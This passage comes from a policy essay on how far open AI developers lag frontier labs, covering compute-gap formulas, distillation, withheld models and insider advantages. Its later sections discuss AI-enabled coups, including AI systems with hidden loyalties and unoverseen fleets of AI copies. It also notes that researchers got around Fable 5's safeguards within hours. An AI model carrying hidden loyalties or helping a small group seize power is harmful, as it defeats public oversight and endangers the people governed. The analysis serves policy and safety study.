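Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, agreed that Moonshot's work on RL, architecture and data had made up for much of its compute shortage. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought that distillation alone couldn't explain the results. OpenAI's Dean Ball was slightly less impressed. In coding sessions, he found K3 comparable to the best public models from the first quarter of 2026, which would put it at least three and a half months behind.

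The lag formula partly supports these people. If the guesses about Anthropic's models are right, Fable 5 took 30 to 100 times as much pretraining compute as K3. At g = 7.5, that gap should take 20 to 27 months to close, or 12 to 19 after a fourfold gain from distillation. By Raschka's measure, however, K3 was 95 days behind the closed models when its weights came out. Anthropic may have used less compute than the guesses suggest, but the guesses would have to be wrong by a very large factor to explain the whole difference. Pretraining compute is evidently a poor predictor of how far a follower will lag on benchmarks.

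That doesn't mean followers can do without compute. Patel also said that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad, so Moonshot may have had more chips than the supply in China would suggest. If so, K3 is better evidence of gaps in the export rules than of what a team can do with few chips. Even if Moonshot saved on training, its users save little when they run K3, because it writes so many tokens.

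Followers seem to be catching up faster. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three periods, of early scaling, reasoning and agents. They report that open models matched the first leading closed model of each period in half the time it took in the period before. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper treats as the start of the agent period. However, they took six months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests. Three periods are too few to establish a trend, especially when the result for one of them depends on which closed model is chosen. The first model of a period is also easier to match than the current best.

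### Diminishing returns

A different argument holds that the leader's compute will gradually stop mattering so much. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer that spends $1,000 on every training run with one that starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both benefit from better algorithms, which multiply effective compute by 2.8 a year, and from cheaper hardware, which multiplies it by 1.4. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year and the big one's 14-fold. They use this formula for loss:

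loss = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

C is effective compute, and 1.7 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. With a starting point of 10^20 FLOP, their assumptions give the following results. The last column shows how long ago the big developer reached the loss that the small one has now.

| Year | Big developer's compute advantage | Difference in loss | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6-fold | 0.12 | 0.5 years |
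| 3 | 45-fold | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 5 | 580-fold | 0.18 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | 340,000-fold | 0.09 | 4.8 years |

The difference in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the compute gap keeps growing. It shrinks because both developers' losses are approaching the same minimum. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson conclude from this that small developers' models will eventually be nearly as good as the best ones.

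Yet the small developer falls further behind in time. By year 10, it would need another nine years to reach its rival's current level. Under the same assumptions, then, the gap shrinks when measured in loss but grows when measured in years.

Which measure matters depends on what people want from a model. In a follow-up to *Meek Models*, the same three researchers and others (Fogelson et al.) prove that two developers' scores eventually converge on any measure with an upper limit, provided both developers' effective compute keeps growing exponentially. On measures without a limit, scores converge only if they grow extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. A percentage score has a limit, but the length of job that a model can finish may not.

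One paper describes two software engineers. The first checks the model's work every few hours and wants those short stretches to be correct, so a cheap model will eventually satisfy this engineer almost as well as an expensive one. The second wants to hand over ever longer projects and will keep noticing the difference. The paper estimates that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, so satisfying the second engineer is expensive.

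In chess, programs with more compute keep beating those with less, but any cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat humans doesn't need a bigger machine. A dangerous capability may work the same way. If a model only has to be good enough to guide a novice through an attack, limiting a rival's compute delays the danger but doesn't prevent it. If attackers and defenders compete directly, a lead may stay valuable for as long as it lasts.

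*Meek Models* is most convincing for models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. It expresses uncertainty about models trained by RL or on synthetic data, which can learn things that the text doesn't contain. Its evidence from real models was mixed. Among models sold at a similar low price, the gap to the best models had narrowed, but among models of similar size it seemed constant or growing. Secrecy is another difficulty, because the argument relies on progress that everyone shares. Fogelson and colleagues reply that the small developer still catches up in the long run if some progress is shared, though it could take much longer.

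Moonshot and DeepSeek aren't "meek" in this sense, since their training compute has grown a great deal. The paper applies more to universities and individuals. But diminishing returns may also help explain why larger followers stay so close to the leaders. Interconnects suggests that extra research compute, purchased data and user data each bring a relatively small advantage, perhaps because performance rises only with the logarithm of compute.

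### If leaders slowed down or withheld their best models

If a leader stopped improving altogether, the formula gives the time a follower would need to catch up, which is 1.1 years for a tenfold gap and g = 7.5. If the leader stopped adding chips but kept tripling the efficiency of its methods each year, the same tenfold gap would shrink only 2.5-fold a year and take 2.5 years to close.

Those figures assume that the follower keeps its pace, which it might not. If the follower's methods only doubled in efficiency each year without a leader to copy, its g would fall from 7.5 to 5, and it would need 1.4 years to reach a leader that had stopped completely. A slowdown by the leader would slow the follower somewhat too, but probably not enough to preserve the lead. On general benchmarks, where the lag is about three months, even a six-month pause could let the best follower catch up with the public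 models.

Withholding the best models, by contrast, would let the leader keep improving while the follower lost the best models to distill from. In the example at the start of this section, losing the fourfold gain from distillation raises the delay from 5 months to 14. That is close to the worst case, because the follower could still learn from older models and from other companies' models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a bigger effect from copying in general, in which China's strategy of following quickly depends on smuggled chips and stolen American advances to keep it one to two years behind instead of four to five. Current lags are already shorter than the one-to-two-year figure.

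Withholding models would also make published lags misleading. If the best public model stopped improving while the leader's private models kept improving, followers would seem to be catching up even as the real gap grew. In July, scaling01 thought something like this was happening and predicted that nobody would talk about catching up once Anthropic and OpenAI released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. That prediction was too confident, at least for Fable 5.1, because 64 days after Anthropic released it, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which matched it on Raschka's index.

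## What insiders keep after a technique is disclosed

A leading company that withholds a model can keep an advantage even over rivals who know how the model works. This advantage benefits insiders, the people in the company who can use its unreleased models, private data and chips. How much of it they keep after a disclosure depends on what was disclosed and who can use it.

### Three kinds of disclosure

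Rivals might learn the recipe for a leader's newest reasoning model, meaning the full method without the data or the weights. The leader might offer the model to outside users, or the weights might become public through a release or a leak. Compute in this table means total compute.

| What gets out | Rival with equal compute | Rival with a tenth of the compute | Outsider with almost none |
|---|---|---|---|
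| The recipe | An equivalent model within weeks or months, if it has similar data | The cheap parts at once, but a weaker model until its compute grows | Understanding, and a method to try on small public models |
| Use of the model | Little that it couldn't soon do itself | A teacher that makes its own compute go several times further | Nearly the full ability, one paid task at a time, until the leader withdraws it |
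| The weights | The model, and as many copies as the leader can run | The model, but a tenth as many copies | A permanent copy, if it can rent chips to run it |

The recipe helps outsiders least, because they can't afford the training it describes. A subscription gives them most of what the model can do. An equal rival gains a lot from the recipe but little from a subscription, because its own models are already nearly as good as the leader's. The leader may also refuse to sell to that rival. Anthropic, for example, has revoked OpenAI's access to Claude.

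Public weights help an outsider less than they seem to. At $3 per chip-hour, renting the 16 H200s needed to hold Kimi K3 would cost $48 an hour, which would buy 3.2 million output tokens at Moonshot's price. Few individuals need that many tokens an hour, so most would do better to pay a company that hosts the model.

Having the weights also makes access permanent. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users and restored access on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Nobody could have suspended access for people who had already downloaded a model's weights. Heim and Pilz call the spread of a capability through published weights irreversible.

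### How long each advantage lasts

Suppose the leader used its chips for 90 days to pretrain the base model and for 10 more days to run RL. A rival with equal compute that already has a similar base model could repeat the RL in 10 days of chip time, plus the time needed to get the method working. Against such a rival, a post-training recipe is an advantage only while it stays secret and for a short time afterward.

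A rival with a tenth of the chips would need 100 days for the RL and 900 days for the base model. If its fleet grew 2.5-fold a year, it could finish the base model in a little over 15 months, but the leader would probably have trained a larger one by then. The rival would also have fewer chips for running the finished model. A large base model and the chips to run it therefore remain advantages after disclosure, at least over rivals with fewer chips. As RL takes more compute, post-training also becomes harder for those rivals to copy.

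A recipe that depends on private RL environments can be hard to copy even for a rival with equal compute, because extra chips do little to speed up building the environments. But the rival can buy substitutes for many of them, so the advantage probably shrinks gradually, though nobody seems to have measured how fast.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, the recipient gets what the model learned from the private training environments without seeing them, and needs no training compute. The recipient still needs inference compute to use the model widely, and would need the environments and a large training run of its own to build a successor.

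### Selling a model with some uses blocked

A leader can also sell a model and keep some of its abilities for insiders. Tarre (2026) reported in *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with safety limits* that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which has fewer limits, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

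At launch, Anthropic also blocked outsiders from using Fable 5 for frontier AI development. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reports that Anthropic's own researchers were using Fable and Mythos to automate much of that work. The block was hidden at first. It made Fable 5 less effective without telling users, whereas other safeguards notified users that a weaker model was answering. The system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, lists three ways to do this: changing the user's prompt, altering the model's internal activity as it runs, and adding a small fine-tuned component.

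Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic estimated the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and decided to make it visible after an outcry. That percentage is a poor measure of how much the restriction matters, because the affected requests may include most of the ones that would help a rival catch up. Interconnects objected on behalf of the affected users, arguing that people who study AI outside the few leading companies help keep it safe.

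Anthropic's stated reason was to keep foreign adversaries from eroding America's lead. Transformer considers two other possible motives, profit and a bigger lead that might make a later pause easier, but concludes that the motive matters less than who gets to decide. Customers can use Fable 5 for nearly everything else, but not for the use that does most to preserve the leader's advantage.

### Keeping a model's existence secret

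Keeping a result secret gives a lab a separate advantage from keeping the method secret, because rivals can't aim for something they don't know is possible. Once they know, they put effort into copying it, which Epoch AI calls a "four minute mile" effect. Keeping the model itself private also prevents rivals from distilling it, since they can't query it.

Claude Mythos Preview lost these two protections at different times. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff had an early version from 24 February 2026 and that the company announced the model on 7 April. For those six weeks, rivals weren't supposed to know it existed. After the announcement, they knew it could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, but only selected partners could use it. The public couldn't buy anything of similar strength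 from Anthropic until Fable 5 came out nine weeks later.

Secrecy before an announcement adds to a developer's head start, on top of the time a rival needs to copy the model. If OpenAI had kept o1 secret for six weeks before announcing it, and DeepSeek had learned nothing in the meantime, OpenAI's head start over R1 would have been about five and a half months instead of four. With six months of secrecy, roughly how long OpenAI used GPT-4 internally before its launch, it would have been about ten months.

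Such secrets are hard to keep. According to *AI #162*, a setup error on Anthropic's website exposed internal documents about Mythos before the company announced it. Employees also talk. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources about the widening gap between AI's power and people's control over it. Rivals can learn from such reports that stronger models exist, but the reports don't let them query those models.

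Developers may withhold models for longer in future. Many of the employees in Mills's report fear that some models are too dangerous to release. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to sell models that greatly speed up AI research, because selling them would help competitors.

### Exclusive access and seizures of power

Besides a commercial advantage, exclusive access could give insiders political power, as *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and officials, who may refuse. If AI can do these people's work, a small group may no longer need them.

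The three researchers identify three risk factors. A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that person. Someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems that everyone else trusts. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that far surpasses humans at things like strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons development. The researchers worry that automated AI research could turn a modest lead into a very large one, and that senior insiders could direct huge numbers of AI copies with little oversight.

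The argument about exclusive access holds only if the lead is much larger than public benchmarks show. A group three months ahead of its rivals has better tools, but probably not ones that could overpower a state. The concern is more serious if AI research is accelerating in secret, because outsiders could not tell how large the lead had become.

In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, armed forces have come to rely on autonomous weapons, and a group with good enough hacking tools might disable some of them and take control of others during a political crisis. The 2026 essay *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* argues that Mythos makes this a nearer threat by reducing the number of people needed for a disruptive attack. Mythos is good evidence that the hacking skill is arriving, but the scenario also requires militaries to deploy such weapons widely, and carrying out a disruptive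 attack is still much less than holding power.

Later writers have broadened the concern beyond coups. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* lists uneven access to advanced models as one of the main routes to extreme concentrations of power. In an interview that Qureshi introduces, Hadshar argues that a small elite could gain such power without a coup, and doubts that checks and balances that evolved to work at human speed will hold against huge, fast AI workforces.

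If Hadshar is right, insiders wouldn't need a secret model to have an advantage. A company with a hundred times as many chips as anyone overseeing it could run a larger AI workforce, even if both used the same public weights.

### Which advantages the remedies remove

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing powerful capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has sole access to them. This would end the insiders' exclusive use of a model. The recipients would also learn that the model exists and be able to check what it can do.

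Sharing wouldn't give regulators the insiders' chips. At the estimated $3,000 to $13,000 a month for each of Steinberger's agents, a regulator with $50 million a year could run between 320 and 1,400, while the leader with 100 racks in the earlier example could run up to 44,000. Sharing would work better as a check on insiders if it came with a guaranteed supply of compute. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) makes a similar point about science, calling for a research commons with the resources to compete rather than openness regardless of the consequences.

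Another of their remedies is transparency about what AI systems can do and how developers use them. This would end secrecy about which capabilities exist, but little else. Governments could prepare for a new capability, but insiders would still be the only people able to use it. Rivals would also learn from public reports which capabilities to pursue. A developer could avoid that by reporting to regulators in confidence, as Delaney and colleagues recommend for information about insider threats.

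California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to report on the risks of internal use every three months or on some other reasonable schedule. The whole period when Mythos Preview was secret could have fallen between two quarterly reports. Delaney and colleagues propose requiring a new report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, which would close that gap.

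Limits on internal use restrict what insiders can do with the advantages they keep, without changing what rivals have. For instance, a company could log its staff's use of powerful models, require several people to approve sensitive work, and train the models to refuse to help anyone, including its own executives, seize power. It is also important to restrict the "helpful-only" version of a model, which lacks the usual safeguards and which developers use for testing. Few employees need it, so restricting it should disrupt little work.

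These limits depend on the people who enforce them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks developers to protect their weights and training systems from threats inside the company as well as outside it. Such protections should stop a rogue engineer, but may not stop an executive who controls the security team. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can fine-tune a model to stop refusing requests. The two state laws require developers to publish and follow a plan for internal risks, but set no minimum standard for its contents.

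*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a more specific limit, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. If a 90-day wait had applied to Mythos Preview from 24 February, Anthropic's researchers could have started using it on 25 May, two weeks before the public could buy Fable 5. The wait would slow the feedback loop in which better models speed up research, but it wouldn't help followers much. Even if the leader's effective compute didn't grow at all during the 90 days, a follower whose effective compute grew 7.5-fold a year would close only a 1.6-fold gap.

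### The risk of sharing more widely

Sharing the model could reduce the danger from insiders, but the main objection is that more people could misuse it. Anthropic decided not to put Mythos Preview on general sale because its ability to find and exploit software flaws could have sped up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* points out that spreading such abilities would also help small groups outside the leading companies to disrupt a government.

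How serious this is depends on whether defenders can use the same model to protect themselves. In cybersecurity they can, if they get access first. But Heim and Pilz warn that biotechnology may strongly favour attackers, in which case giving both sides a better model could make things worse.

Safeguards let a company sell a model to the public while blocking dangerous requests, but they can fail, and they also block useful work. Transformer reports that researchers at AISI got around Fable 5's safeguards within a few hours. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that legitimate biologists can't use Fable for professional research or drug development, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design go to a weaker model. The company plans to give trusted biologists fuller access.

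Giving vetted groups access to a model is probably better than keeping it secret or releasing its weights. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase use Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems. This gives defenders a head start without giving every attacker the same tool, and the developer can cut off a partner that misuses the model.

Under Glasswing, Anthropic chooses who can defend themselves, with no agreed public criteria. Glasswing can also do little to restrain Anthropic itself if the partners' access depends on Anthropic's approval. An independent body with its own chips and a legal right to the model would be a stronger check, though anyone planning to seize power would then have a reason to infiltrate that body too.
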